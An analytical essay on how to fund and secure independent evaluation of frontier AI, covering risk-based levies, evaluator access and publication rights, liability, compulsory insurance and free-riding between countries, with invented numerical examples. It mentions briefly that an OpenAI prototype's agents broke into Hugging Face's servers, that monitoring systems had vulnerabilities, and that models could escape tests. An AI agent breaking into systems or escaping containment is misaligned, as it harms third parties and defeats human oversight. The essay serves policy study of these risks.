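| Developer | Revenue | Training compute | Expected external harm | Bill by revenue | Bill by compute | Bill by risk |
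|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | $50 billion | 3 units | $100 million | $50 million | $30 million | $10 million |
| B | $40 billion | 5 units | $300 million | $40 million | $50 million | $30 million |
| C | $10 billion | 2 units | $600 million | $10 million | $20 million | $60 million |

Revenue is fairly easy to check and roughly matches what each developer can afford. But C, which creates the most risk, pays the least. A company with many products could also record its AI income under another heading, and one that built dangerous prototypes without selling them would pay almost nothing.

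Fees based on compute match the cost of oversight more closely, because the largest training runs tend to produce the models that need the most testing. But they also reward developers for using less compute in training, which does not necessarily make a model safer. Developer C would still pay less than the others.

Charging by risk is the only one of these rules that rewards C for becoming safer. If C improved its sandboxes and halved its expected harm to $300 million, its bill would fall from $60 million to about $43 million. C would therefore spend up to about $17 million on an improvement worth $300 million to outsiders. Because the fund still needs $100 million, A and B would have to pay the difference, even though their models had not changed. If all three developers halved their risk, their bills would stay the same.

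The fund could instead charge 10 cents for every dollar of expected harm. C would then save $30 million by improving its sandboxes, and A and B would pay no more than before. But the fund's income would drop to $70 million, so it would have to cut its evaluations or raise the rate.

A charge based on risk also makes a lenient assessment valuable. C would save the same $17 million if the assessor halved its risk estimate but the actual risk stayed the same. The fund would therefore need assigned assessors and unannounced re-checks before it could rely on this rule. Until then, it could charge by revenue or compute and use a separate corrective charge to reward safer models.

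### Access and the right to publish

An evaluator that takes no money from a developer still needs access to the developer's models, records and staff. CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*, a Reuters report from October 2026, says that Anthropic and OpenAI had sought significant control over what outside reviewers could publish because the companies feared trade secrets would leak.

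That month, Anthropic settled on terms that gave METR a good deal of freedom. Six METR employees received company hardware, office space and about as much access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams have. Anthropic cannot veto their findings on risks, incidents and its practices. Anthropic can require narrowly defined redactions, but METR can publicly object to them if it does not reveal what was removed. Customer data, legally privileged information and model architecture (the internal design of a model) remain off limits.

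Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says that evaluators should not own equity in the company they assess, or depend on it financially or operationally. However, operational independence is hard to achieve for a team that works in Anthropic's offices on Anthropic's computers.

Other evaluators have weaker rights. At the lowest of Anthropic's three levels of access, an evaluator does a narrow investigation and needs the company's approval to publish. SecureBio, a non-profit that works on biological risks, is reviewing part of an Anthropic risk report at this level. According to CNA, Anthropic will consider giving SecureBio more access and wider publication rights after the review. An evaluator in this position can gain from pleasing the developer, whether or not it is paid, though SecureBio may well be completely candid.

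The terms of the inquiry into the Hugging Face breach gave OpenAI more control. Redwood Research explains that the investigators could describe the general scope and terms of their work, but OpenAI could redact any other non-public information. OpenAI also commented on the draft, and the investigators changed its structure, emphasis and tone and corrected errors. Their report opens with a statement that OpenAI removed nothing important to the conclusions, except where the report says otherwise. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, a pilot with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, carries a similar statement. This is a useful safeguard because it alerts readers when something important is missing, though they have to trust the evaluator's judgment of what is important.

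Some findings have stayed almost entirely private. In March 2026, METR (2026) reported that it had tested Anthropic's system for monitoring AI agents and found several new vulnerabilities. The 26-page report went to Anthropic, and some METR staff saw a redacted version. There was good reason for secrecy, since an attacker could have used the details. But outsiders had to rely on METR's summary, in which it concluded that the flaws did not severely undermine Anthropic's main claims.

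Developers also have reason to worry about their evaluators' security. METR disclosed two incidents in 2026. In one, attackers stole a key that gave access to public models, and in the other, they systematically probed its public systems. METR believes the attackers reached no sensitive information. Having evaluators work on the developer's premises lowers this risk but makes them more dependent on the developer.

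### The dismissals at OpenAI

Evaluators need employees to explain what a company's records mean and where to look. Around the start of October 2026, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang. Korbak had been the technical contact for METR and Redwood during the inquiry into the breach, according to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026). Balesni says he also helped investigate the breach.

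OpenAI says that the three researchers "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information". It told NPR that they had done so more than once, and not only in their work with an outside evaluator. A research leader wrote in an internal memo that OpenAI does not dismiss people for raising concerns and that it strongly agreed with the researchers' recommendations, including one to keep working with outside researchers.

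The researchers dispute the company's explanation. Korbak wrote that OpenAI told him, only orally and without details, that the reason was how he had communicated with METR. Balesni says that OpenAI told him he was speaking too much to outside safety organisations. Wang says that OpenAI cited her access to an executive's email, access she had earlier asked the company to remove. All three deny sharing confidential information with anyone outside OpenAI.

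The dismissals followed an investigation into a leak. On 1 September the news site The Information had published a story about the techniques behind OpenAI's Astra model. According to *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*, a Wall Street Journal report carried by Hindustan Times, OpenAI suspected the three of giving an outside safety researcher secrets about its model designs. Balesni says the company's investigators named Ryan Greenblatt, who had worked on the breach inquiry for METR. Greenblatt denies being the source of any leak of confidential information to the site. The investigators also found that some of the three had used disappearing messages on the encrypted messaging app Signal. OpenAI says it had not approved the app, but that its use was not the only reason for the dismissals.

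It is unclear from the public accounts who is right. A company is entitled to dismiss staff who leak its secrets, but even a justified dismissal can make other employees more cautious with evaluators if they don't know which conversations broke the rules. Korbak says former colleagues are now afraid to talk to third parties, and he wants companies to set clear rules for contact with auditors. Anthropic has written such a rule, under which employees should share information with METR unless it belongs to an excluded category.

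One of those categories, model architecture, matters for safety. Many current models write out their reasoning before they answer or act, and OpenAI's staff used this reasoning to work out what the agents had done in July. Balesni had argued inside the company against designs that would hide it from people. An evaluator barred from learning about a model's architecture may be unable to warn that the next model will be harder to monitor.

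Later in October, OpenAI said it had run a pilot in which METR and Redwood researchers assessed its safety systems from inside the company. According to Hindustan Times, METR said OpenAI had redacted some of the findings.

### Rules that would protect evaluators

METR proposed in October that developers allow private interviews with staff, let evaluators publish promptly, and disclose redactions and limits on access. Private interviews would help employees who are afraid to speak in front of their managers. Koivula and Tlaie would add a protected channel for evaluators to report interference, with penalties for companies that retaliate. To help in a case like OpenAI's, the channel would also have to be open to the developer's staff.

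*Frontier AI Auditing* would require evaluators and developers to disclose their financial relationships, and would make people wait before moving from one to the other. Evaluators would choose their own measures instead of checking only those a developer had selected. A developer could correct factual errors but not influence the conclusions. The paper also calls for urgent work on ways of paying auditors that make them less dependent on the companies they audit.

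The paper proposes four levels of assurance, so that readers can tell how much an auditor could verify. At the lower levels, the auditor relies heavily on what the company provides. At the highest level, the auditor could rule out any serious deception by the company, but the paper says that the top two levels are not yet feasible. Reports would also state the conditions under which their findings hold, and the findings would lapse when those conditions changed. For example, an assessment of a sandbox would lapse if the developer gave its agents new access to the internet.

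Several contributors to the paper work for organisations that assess AI models, including METR and Apollo Research, and these organisations could gain from more demand for audits. But the proposals would restrict them too. A waiting period would be especially burdensome in such a small field, so a government might begin with a short one, or bar people only from assessing their former employer.

The paper recommends standard terms of engagement to stop developers from shopping for favourable auditors, and this may be its most useful proposal for the publication of findings. If every contract let the evaluator publish within 60 days, for example, a developer could not reject one evaluator for insisting on that right and hire another that had waived it.

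## Liability and compulsory insurance

Liability, the legal duty to compensate people one has harmed, can give a developer a reason to want honest tests even if no government chooses the tests or sets a charge in advance. The strength of that reason depends on how much the developer could lose, which is limited to the assets it has.

### Too little to lose

A party is judgment-proof if it has too few assets to pay for the harm it may cause. In *The Judgment Proof Problem*, Shavell (1986) showed that such a party treats any liability above its assets as a penalty equal to its assets. Someone with $30,000 has no more reason to prevent a $100,000 accident than a $30,000 one.

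The same reasoning applies to the invented $20 million test, which cuts the chance of a $5 billion loss to outsiders from 2% to 0.8%. A developer with $1 billion in assets would lose all of them if that loss occurred, so the test is worth at most 1.2% of $1 billion to it, or $12 million. It skips the test. If L is the most the developer can lose, the test breaks even when

0.012 × L = $20 million, so L is about $1.67 billion.

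This assumes that victims always sue and win. A rich developer that expects to pay damages only one time in four gains $15.6 million from the test, so it also skips it. Limited funds and a moderate chance of escaping liability can also combine to prevent testing. A developer with $3 billion would test if victims were certain to win, and a much richer one would test if they had an even chance. But a developer with $3 billion that faces an even chance gains only about $18 million from the test, so it doesn't run it.

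These figures assume strict liability, under which the developer pays for any harm it causes. Under a negligence rule, it pays only if it failed to take reasonable care. If courts counted the test as reasonable care, a developer with just $1.02 billion at stake would run it, because testing would remove its liability instead of making it less likely. Shavell found the same effect in his general model. However, people harmed by a fault that the test missed would then receive nothing. Judges would also have to know which tests a careful developer runs, and those tests keep changing.

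### Liability compared with rules set in advance

Governments can also order precautions before anyone is hurt. *Liability for Harm Versus Regulation of Safety* (Shavell, 1983) names four considerations that determine whether liability or regulation works better: who knows more about the risk, whether the responsible party could pay for the harm, whether anyone would sue it, and what each system costs to run. Liability is preferable when companies understand their risks better than officials do, because it lets them choose their precautions. Regulation is preferable when companies could not pay for the harm or would probably not be sued.

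| Harm | Who knows most about the risk | Can the developer pay? | Will victims sue and win? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Break-in at one company | Developer | Usually | Possibly, if the company can trace the attack and prove fault |
| Small losses to millions of households | Developer | Usually | Seldom, unless they can sue together |
| Engineered pandemic | Developer knows the model, governments know more about the pathogens | No | Very unlikely |

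The cost of running each system matters less here. Lawsuits cost money only after harm occurs, while a regulator has to pay inspectors every year. But by some American estimates, the legal system spends a dollar or more for each dollar a victim receives.

Shavell (1984) concluded in *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation* that using both liability and regulation is generally best, because regulators know too little about risks and companies sometimes avoid paying for the harm they cause. In the example, a regulator might order the $20 million test without knowing about the $10 million change in training that also makes the fault less likely. A developer that had already run the test would make that change voluntarily if it stood to lose at least $2.5 billion.

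### Which developers are judgment-proof

The largest companies would run short of assets only in a very large disaster. Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, notes that Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon each have net assets in the hundreds of billions of dollars, and estimates that no company can buy more than about $20 billion of liability cover. Any of the four could therefore pay for a loss of that size itself, so compulsory insurance would add little to the money available to victims. It would add much more for a small developer.

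Trout thinks insurance could still make the large developers more careful, for other reasons. They are racing for market share, their founders may be overconfident, and much of the safety research that one company pays for also helps its rivals. The Institute for Law & AI compares this last problem with fire protection. A fire-resistant house also protects the houses next door, but its owner doesn't count that benefit. An insurer that covers the whole street does. (Trout works for a company that underwrites AI risks, though he says it did not fund his research.)

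### How insurance changes the developer's decision

Developers with few assets are unlikely to buy enough insurance voluntarily. In Shavell's example, if the person with $30,000 insures against a $100,000 liability, 70% of his premium covers losses he could not have paid. Some governments therefore make insurance compulsory for risky activities, such as driving or transporting hazardous waste.

Whether compulsory insurance makes people more careful depends mostly on what the insurer can observe. *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance* (Shavell, 2005) concludes that cover tends to improve care when the insurer can see how careful a customer is and adjust the premium to match. When the insurer cannot do this, cover tends to make the customer less careful, which economists call moral hazard. The table applies this to the developer with $1 billion, assuming that victims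 always win and that premiums equal expected claims.

| Compulsory cover | Does the premium fall if the developer tests? | Value of the test to the developer | Does it test? |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | $12 million | No |
| $2 billion | Yes | $36 million | Yes |
| $2 billion | No | $12 million | No |
| $5 billion | Yes | $60.6 million | Yes |
| $5 billion | No | $0.6 million | No |

In the last row, the insurer pays the outsiders' whole loss, so the developer has almost no reason to be careful. If an equally good test cost only $5 million, the developer would run it without insurance but not with this policy. To avoid this, an insurer has to find out what the developer does, by paying for evaluations or requiring them.

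### Weil's proposal

The law professor Gabriel Weil wants insurers to take over the job that several recent laws and bills give to independent verification organisations (IVOs). He argues in *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* (Weil, 2026) that a developer will choose a lenient verifier if it can, whereas an insurer loses money when it underestimates a risk.

His plan starts by legally requiring frontier developers to carry a minimum amount of liability insurance. The government would set the amount and check that insurers could pay, but it wouldn't need to evaluate any models. Each policy would cover a developer's operations as a whole for one year. Some changes would require a new assessment, including a new frontier training run, the release of a model's weights, and abilities beyond those the insurer had evaluated.

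The insurer would then act as the verifier. It could hire its own specialists or pay an independent evaluator, and set the premium according to the model's training compute, test results and planned uses. A developer whose systems were hard to assess would pay more, so it could save money by giving evaluators better access. The insurer could also require repairs as a condition of cover and keep checking during the year. Weil would make developers bear part of each loss so that they still had a reason to be careful.

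Other frontier developers could be made to cover losses that a developer and its insurer cannot pay. Weil calls this shared residual liability. If a model caused $60 billion of damage and its developer and insurer could pay only $20 billion, four other developers sharing the rest equally would each owe $10 billion. This arrangement would give each developer a reason to check that its rivals were testing properly, although careful companies would also have to pay for a careless one. To check, developers would need to see some of each other's secrets, and competition authorities might object.

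In AXRP's interview *Suing Labs for AI Risk with Gabriel Weil* (2024), Weil argues that compensation alone is not enough for the largest disasters, because a company that killed a million people would go bankrupt long before it had paid. He proposes that courts award punitive damages, which are added to compensation, after near misses. Suppose a careless practice has a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing a $1 trillion catastrophe and a 1 in 10 chance of causing a $100 million accident that exposes the danger. The catastrophe has an expected cost of $1 billion, so awarding $10 billion in punitive damages after the smaller accident would make the developer bear that cost on average.

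American courts would probably resist an award of that size. In 2003 the US Supreme Court said that few punitive awards of ten or more times the compensation would be constitutional, and this one would be 100 times the compensation. Developers would also have a strong reason to hide near misses. Weil recognises that insurers cannot price the most extreme risks accurately, so he would keep public oversight of those risks, make insurers disclose their assessments and hold them liable for false ones.

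### The history of insurers as safety inspectors

Weil's main precedent is Underwriters Laboratories (UL), whose mark appears on billions of products. Fire insurers backed its founding in 1894 because they needed honest assessments of electrical equipment, which was then new and dangerous. Manufacturers now pay for UL's tests. Weil thinks this arrangement still works because a product's buyers are usually the people it might hurt, whereas frontier AI can harm strangers. Faulty wiring can burn down a neighbour's house too, but it usually burns the customer's own house first. A company that rents an AI agent may not suffer when the agent breaks into someone else's servers.

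His second example is the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, which crash-tests new cars. It shows that insurers can pay for rigorous tests but may take a long time to start. Massachusetts made car insurance compulsory in 1927. Insurers founded the institute in 1959, and it began publishing ratings from frontal crash tests in 1995.

Compulsory car insurance may have made driving more dangerous. Alma Cohen and Rajeev Dehejia (2004) examined American states from 1970 to 1998, when many states made insurance compulsory, and found that wider insurance cover led to more traffic deaths. A car insurer can check a driver's record but, at least in those years, could seldom observe how the person drove. An AI insurer could observe more if developers had to keep detailed records and share them.

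The Price-Anderson Act of 1957, which covers American nuclear power, is the closest precedent for insuring a catastrophic risk. Weil cites it as evidence that insurers can price the risk of reactors that have never melted down. Insurers did so, but would cover only $60 million per reactor. The government promised up to $500 million more, and the act capped an operator's total liability at the combined $560 million. In 1975 Congress added the shared payments that Weil admires, under which the operator of each reactor can now owe more than $150 million for an accident at any other American reactor. This brings the total available to about $16 billion.

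Nuclear operators also have to satisfy a federal regulator that can close a plant, so their safety record is weak evidence of what insurance would achieve alone. However, the history supports Weil's idea that companies will watch one another when one company's accident can hurt them all. After the Three Mile Island accident in 1979, the operators set up an institute to inspect each other's plants. They feared that another accident would threaten the industry's future, as well as require them to pay a share of the damages.

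Elsewhere, insurers have sometimes done little to reduce risk. In *Ensuring Corporate Misconduct* (2010), Tom Baker and Sean Griffith interviewed sellers and buyers of insurance for company directors and found that insurers hardly monitored how those companies were run. Trout describes other cases in which insurers charged too little to win customers, or encouraged customers to comply superficially or hide information. Such underpricing is a problem for Weil, who relies on competition to keep prices accurate. An insurer that undercharges for a disaster with a 2% chance each year will probably look profitable for a long time, since there is about an 82% chance that no such disaster will happen in ten years.

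Trout would therefore limit competition. He proposes a narrow requirement that developers insure against catastrophes, ideally through a single mutual insurer that the major developers own together. He would not let a developer meet the requirement with a "pure captive", an insurer that the developer owns and that covers only that developer. A mutual could spread the cost of safety research across the industry and would have no rival to undercut. But the companies it was supposed to discipline would own it, and all of them might prefer lenient rules.

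### The AI insurance market in 2026

In 2026 some insurers were withdrawing from AI risks while others were beginning to sell cover for them. Trout reports that brokers expect developers' usual business policies to cover most small AI losses so far, such as those from false answers or copyright claims, though few of these policies mention AI. National Law Review's *The New AI Coverage Fight* describes how insurers are ending this "silent AI" cover, partly through new standard clauses that took effect in January. One excludes injuries and property damage arising from generative AI. Insurers had filed 2,369 generative AI exclusions across 49 states by the middle of the year, according to a review cited in Bloomberg Law's *What Anthropic’s IPO Reveals About AI and Insurance Exposures*.

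An insurer may file an exclusion without using it. AI Central's *The coverage gap* reports that AIG, one of the companies that sought permission to exclude AI claims, told a regulator it had no immediate plans to do so. But older exclusions already limit cover for catastrophes. Trout considers it almost certain that existing policies exclude warlike acts, nuclear harm and the failure of critical infrastructure. An AI developer's policy might therefore not pay the victims of an attack on a town's water pumps.

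Specialist policies are small compared with the losses that worry developers. According to Hindustan Times' *AI runs into its next big obstacle*, Munich Re offers up to $50 million of cover for errors by AI models. In the test example, a $20 million test would reduce the premium on a $50 million policy by only $600,000. The head of Testudo, a British AI insurer, says the biggest developers want billions of dollars of cover, which "just doesn't exist on planet Earth". Specialist AI insurers estimate the biggest companies' potential liabilities at tens or even hundreds of billions of dollars, though they have an interest in making the need for cover look large.

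Anthropic has also warned that the whole insurance industry might lack the capacity or expertise to cover a catastrophic AI incident. The warning appears in the registration statement for its stock market listing, quoted in National Law Review's *Anthropic’s IPO Filing Raises Big Insurance Question*.

The new policies can also have large gaps. Bloomberg Law describes some that cover only a "declared and scheduled" model used for its declared purpose, and others that exclude systems whose behaviour the customer can't explain. The first kind would probably not have covered the OpenAI prototype that broke into Hugging Face in July, and the second could exclude almost any frontier model. A compulsory insurance law would have to forbid such restrictions, or developers could comply by buying policies that cover very little.

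### Setting a price without past losses

Insurers usually estimate the chance of a loss from similar past losses, and frontier AI has few. Weil replies that insurers have covered new risks before, including satellite launches, and that an insurer only needs a price at which it is willing to provide coverage. It can charge more if there is little evidence.

That would protect the insurer, but it might not make a developer safer. If an insurer charged every developer $100 million because it could not tell them apart, the premium would work like a flat levy, and no developer would save anything by testing. The insurer has to be able to recognise a safer developer. Freedman and Hadfield (2026), in *AI labs shouldn’t be allowed to grade their own homework*, therefore put verification first. They argue that an insurance market is hard to build now because insurers have no trusted outside assessments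 of catastrophic risk, and that licensed IVOs could supply them. (Freedman runs Fathom, a non-profit that wrote model legislation for IVOs.)

The two plans could work together. An insurer could commission and pay for the IVO's report, so the evaluator would answer to a client that loses money if the report is too favourable. Insurers could start by covering break-ins and other fairly common incidents, which will produce a record of losses sooner than catastrophes will.

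### One fault that produces thousands of claims

Insurers rely on most of their customers not having accidents at the same time. Suppose an insurer covers 10,000 companies, each with a 1% chance of losing $1 million in a year. It expects to pay $100 million. If the losses are independent, it will almost always pay between $70 million and $130 million. But if all the companies use the same model and a single fault would hit them all, the insurer has a 99% chance of paying nothing and a 1% chance of owing $10 billion.

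In The Decoder's *Major insurers seek to exclude AI-related risks from corporate policies*, Kevin Kalinich of the insurance broker Aon says the industry could handle a single $400 million loss but not thousands of claims caused by one provider's error. Insurers can pass some of this risk to reinsurers, which insure insurers, but so many companies now rely on the same few models that reinsurers may be exposed to the same fault.

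Reti and Weil (2026), in *Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable*, suggest that developers issue catastrophe bonds, which would pass part of the risk to investors. A separate legal entity would hold the investors' money in safe assets, and the developer would pay the investors regular interest. If a catastrophe met the bond's conditions, that money would go towards the losses. Because the money is already set aside, the entity can't go bankrupt in the disaster. They add that regulators could require these bonds as a condition of a licence. However, investors who own many kinds of bonds may not study each developer closely, so they might demand a high return without asking for better tests.

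### Proving which model caused the harm

Liability depends on tracing the harm to somebody. Hugging Face didn't know whose agents had attacked it until OpenAI made the connection. Tracing is harder when a criminal uses a model that anyone can download, or when agents from several companies interact. Trout doubts that courts would hold developers liable for many harms from such interactions, because it would be so hard to show who caused them.

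Proportional liability could help. Suppose the evidence shows a 30% chance that a developer's model caused a $1 billion loss. The developer would pay nothing under the usual civil standard, which requires proof that the model more likely than not caused the loss, but would pay $300 million under a proportional rule. Courts would need good estimates of those chances, and developers might have to keep records of what their agents did.

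A liability insurer pays only when its customer is liable, so insurance does not solve this problem. Weil and Arnold (2025), in *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group*, told California's advisers that without liability, insurance probably will not make companies bear the costs they cause. A legislature that required insurance but left the developer's duty to victims unclear might achieve very little.

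### Losses beyond any insurer's capital

Some catastrophes would cost more than insurers could pay. Weil cites an estimate that COVID-19 cost the United States $16 trillion. According to Trout, American property and casualty insurers have about $1.1 trillion in total surplus capital, which must also cover hurricanes, fires and car crashes. An insurer facing a loss of that size is itself judgment-proof, so it has too little reason to look for the danger.

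The government could pay for losses above a set amount, as it does for terrorism insurance in the United States. That would help victims, but a developer that expected the government to pay would have less reason to prevent a disaster. Trout suggests the government charge developers a premium based on the risk, which would work like a corrective charge and be just as hard to set.

Weil argues that precautions against smaller losses also reduce the risk of extreme ones. Better sandboxes and closer monitoring would have helped in July, and might also stop a much more dangerous model from escaping. The argument is weaker for engineered viruses. A filter that blocks requests for help making a virus prevents few of the everyday accidents that lead to insurance claims, so an insurer would gain little by paying to test it. A legal requirement is therefore a more reliable way to get such filters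 tested than insurance premiums.

### What an insurer would decide

When insurance is compulsory, an insurer's refusal works like a ban. Nearly all major oil ports require tankers to carry liability cover, and CSIS's *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* describes how Iran's oil exports fell sharply when ships carrying its oil could not get that cover. If frontier developers also had to carry liability cover, an insurer could stop a training run by refusing to insure it, or demand better sandboxes first, which few outside evaluators have the power to do today.

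An insurer would use this power to limit the claims it has to pay. Before an accident, its interests are fairly close to those of the people at risk, since both want to prevent one, but afterwards it gains by disputing their claims. For a high enough premium, it may also accept a risk that those people would reject. If a policy pays at most $1 billion, the insurer loses the same amount whether an accident costs $1 billion or $1 trillion.

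Compulsory insurance leaves someone other than the insurer to decide how much risk is acceptable. Legislators decide part of this when they set the minimum cover and the permitted exclusions, and people who may be harmed could reasonably ask for a say in both. But however much cover the law requires, insurers have no reason to count harms that no court will make them pay for, such as losses to future generations or losses too small for anyone to sue over. They also have little reason to pay for tests that protect people abroad if those people cannot win and enforce a judgment against the developer.

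## Why harms that cross borders lead to too little evaluation

Governments, like insurers, have little reason to pay to protect people abroad. A jurisdiction that decided alone and received 40% of the benefit bought five units of evaluation, although eight would have been best for everyone. When many countries choose at once, each can also wait for another to pay.

### Seven countries

This example uses the same invented figures, in millions of dollars. A unit of evaluation costs 20, and once the world has q units, one more is worth 100 − 10q. One large country receives 40% of that benefit, and six small countries receive 10% each. A unit that any of them buys protects all seven.

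The large country buys five units, as before, and the small countries buy none because their shares are too small to justify even one. The large country therefore pays the whole $100 million and receives a benefit of $150 million, while each small country receives $37.5 million without paying anything.

Three more units would cost $60 million and add $105 million of benefit. If the large country paid $24 million of that and each small country $6 million, the large country would gain $18 million and each small one $4.5 million.

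The bargain may still fail, because a small country does better by staying out while the others go ahead. If one stayed out, the remaining six would buy about 2.8 more units, and the country outside would gain $10 million without paying. If members always buy the amount that is best for them jointly and split the additional cost in proportion to benefit, the large country can keep only one small partner. With two or more, each small member would gain by leaving. The large country and its one partner would buy one more unit, and the five outsiders would receive $22.5 million of the $25 million gain.

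The seven could agree that nobody pays unless everyone does, so that a country that refused would lose its $4.5 million. But the threat is hard to believe, because the other six would still gain about $35 million by going ahead without it. Barrett (1999) explains that states with no authority above them may be unable to sustain the efficient outcome. Repeated dealings can help, since countries can punish one another later. Cutting evaluation is a poorly targeted punishment, though, because it hurts every country, not only the one that refused to pay.

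### Why large members carry more than their share

In *An Economic Theory of Alliances*, Olson and Zeckhauser (1966) found the same pattern in military spending. In their model, Big Atlantis values defence more than its ally, Little Atlantis, and each pays the full cost of whatever it adds. In the simplest version, Big Atlantis buys as much defence as it would alone and Little Atlantis buys none. The imbalance shrinks but does not disappear once the model includes the money that free protection saves Little Atlantis, some of which it may spend on defence.

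They tested the model on 14 members of NATO, the Western military alliance, using 1964 figures. Countries with larger economies tended to spend a larger percentage of their income on defence. The rank correlation was 0.49, where 1 means the two orderings match exactly. The United States spent 9% and Luxembourg 1.7%. Portugal was a striking exception at 7.7%, but it was fighting an independence movement in Angola for its own purposes. Without Portugal, the correlation rises to about 0.73. The sample is small, however, and much American military spending served aims outside Europe.

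A more informative comparison is NATO's shared depots and pipelines, for which members paid negotiated percentages of the cost. Here the smaller economies tended to pay more relative to their income, and Norway's contribution was about seven times that of the United States on this measure. Olson and Zeckhauser attribute the reversal mainly to the fixed percentages. But some small members also had private reasons to pay, because the facilities stood in continental Europe, brought in foreign money and eventually became the property of the host countries.

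When each country pays a fixed percentage of the cost of evaluation, an additional unit costs each country less, as it would under a matching grant. If the large country in the example paid 40% of the cost of every additional unit and each of the six small countries paid 10%, all seven would want eight units.

Getting small countries to accept such percentages is difficult because they have a strong bargaining position. The large country could threaten to stop buying evaluation, but if it did so, it would lose a net benefit of $50 million, which is far more than the small countries' contributions would be worth to it.

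Olson and Zeckhauser also concluded that distrust can help an alliance, since members that are suspicious of one another keep larger forces. A government that doubts foreign evaluators might similarly pay for its own. Some of that work would duplicate tests done elsewhere, but the world might end up with more evaluation than if every government relied on the largest one to do it.

### Best efforts and weakest links

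In the seven-country example, everyone's units are added together. Hirshleifer (1983), in *From weakest-link to best-shot*, examined two other ways efforts can combine. Under the best-shot rule, everyone receives the largest amount that any one member provides, and under the weakest-link rule, everyone receives the smallest. He showed that underprovision is worse under the best-shot rule than when efforts add up, and milder under the weakest-link rule. Laboratory experiments by Harrison and Hirshleifer (1989), in *An Experimental Evaluation of Weakest Link/Best Shot Models of Public Goods*, strongly supported the prediction.

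The economist Scott Barrett applied these distinctions to countries in his 2007 book *Why Cooperate?*. According to Anomaly's *Book Review* (2009), Barrett's example of a best-effort good is a system for deflecting an asteroid, which one capable country could build for everyone. Wiping out polio is a weakest-link good because the virus can return from any country where it survives. Slowing climate change depends on the total effort of all countries. In *Examining AI Safety as a Global Public Good* (2025), Blomquist, Siegel and colleagues draw lessons for AI from climate change, nuclear safety and global health. However, a lesson from one of these fields applies only to the parts of AI safety where efforts combine in the same way.

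A published evaluation of a particular model is mostly a best-effort good, since weaker studies of the same model add little. If the evaluation costs $20 million and is worth $100 million to the seven countries, the large country gains $40 million, so it pays for the evaluation. The small countries pay nothing, which may be unfair but does not reduce anyone's protection.

Best effort fails when no country gains enough to pay alone, or when several do and each waits for another. Suppose two countries would each gain $40 million from the same $20 million evaluation. Each prefers that the other pay. If they choose without consulting each other, one possible equilibrium is that each pays half the time. Neither then pays in a quarter of cases, and both pay for the same work in another quarter. They could avoid both outcomes by taking turns.

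Limits on releasing a model's weights follow the weakest-link rule much more closely. If six countries forbid the release of a model that can help design a virus, and a developer in a seventh publishes a similar one, people everywhere can download it and nobody can recall the copies.

Suppose enforcing a limit costs each country $5 million and protects them only if all seven do it. If that protection is worth $40 million to the large country and $10 million to each small one, no country gains by shirking. But if it is worth only $3 million to one small country, that country will refuse, and the other six will waste whatever they spend on enforcement. They could pay it $3 million to take part. It would then come out $1 million ahead, and the other six would still gain $57 million between them after costs.

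Containment during training and testing is less clear-cut, because every developer can cause a separate escape. Suppose six countries each have a 1% yearly chance of a serious escape and a seventh has a 10% chance. The chance of at least one escape is about 15%. If the first six eliminated their risk entirely, that chance would fall to 10%. If the seventh instead cut its risk to 1%, it would fall to about 7%.

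*Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) rates how ready governments are to manage frontier AI. It finds that evaluation and verification are among the weaker areas and that richer countries are better prepared. For containment, the weakest link is the laxest country able to host a test of a frontier model. This need not be one of the poorest countries, because a country with no frontier developer and no large data centre cannot let a frontier model escape from a test. Poorer countries need money more urgently to protect their own hospitals and water systems than to contain tests.

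| Task | How efforts combine | Who should pay |
|---|---|---|
| Publishing a test method or one model's results | Mostly best effort | Developers through a levy, or the most exposed large countries until one exists |
| Testing in many languages, collecting incident reports | Total effort | All countries, by fixed percentages |
| Containing models in training and tests | Close to weakest link | Each developer, with foreign help for inspectors where they are lacking |
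| Limiting the release of weights | Weakest link | Developers bear the cost of delay, though other countries may have to compensate the laxest one |

### What the host country gains

The large country in the example had no stake in the developer. A country that hosts one collects much of its tax and wages, while most of the harm may fall abroad. Suppose that each unit of evaluation also costs the large country $10 million because delayed models lose sales to foreign rivals. The sales are not lost to the world, so eight units are still best overall. But a unit now costs the host 30:

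0.4 × (100 − 10q) = 30, so q = 2.5.

The host buys half as much evaluation as before, even though its residents are just as exposed. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) describes a similar temptation for countries, which benefit when others restrict dangerous AI but want to stay free to develop it themselves.

Small countries have the strongest reason to attract developers with lax rules. In an earlier example, a $20 million test reduced outsiders' expected loss from $100 million to $40 million. If a country with a tenth of the exposure lets a developer skip that test, it bears only $6 million of the additional $60 million in expected loss, so it gains if the developer brings it more than $6 million in taxes and wages. The large country, with 40% of the exposure, would need more than $24 million.

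The developer can help pay for this. It would save $59.4 million by escaping a charge for the full harm, so it could give the small country $10 million and have $49.4 million left to cover the cost of moving. In the model in *AI regulation* (Lancieri, Edelson and Bechtold, 2025), a company can comply with regulation, evade it or leave, and it can share its gains in this way with a jurisdiction that regulates lightly. The model shows why such havens might form, but it is not evidence that frontier developers have moved to them.

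The United Nations University compares companies that exploit gaps between AI rules to merchants who avoided a king's tax by docking further along the coast. The comparison understates the problem, because a country that drives a developer away is still exposed to its models.

Inference Magazine's *AI and Jurisdictional Choice* argues that governments race to the bottom wherever companies have a wide choice of jurisdiction, and notes that Tesla and SpaceX have moved their legal homes to Texas. Changing a legal home takes little more than paperwork, but moving a training programme means finding electricity, computer chips and specialists elsewhere. A rule attached to the place where training happens is therefore harder to escape than one attached to the company's registration.

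Some economists welcome competition between governments because a government that ordered pointless tests would lose developers, and so has a reason to order only useful ones. But von Hagen observes that the theories in which competition works well usually assume many small jurisdictions and no taxpayer with market power. Frontier AI has a handful of developers, each valuable enough to negotiate with a government over its rules.

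Agrawal and colleagues describe a model in which governments compete for polluting businesses yet set efficient taxes without a central authority. A higher tax drives away a business but also spares residents some of its pollution, which offsets the temptation to undercut other places. That reasoning applies to data centre noise but not to hacking, because an AI agent can reach a hospital's servers as easily from another continent as from nearby.

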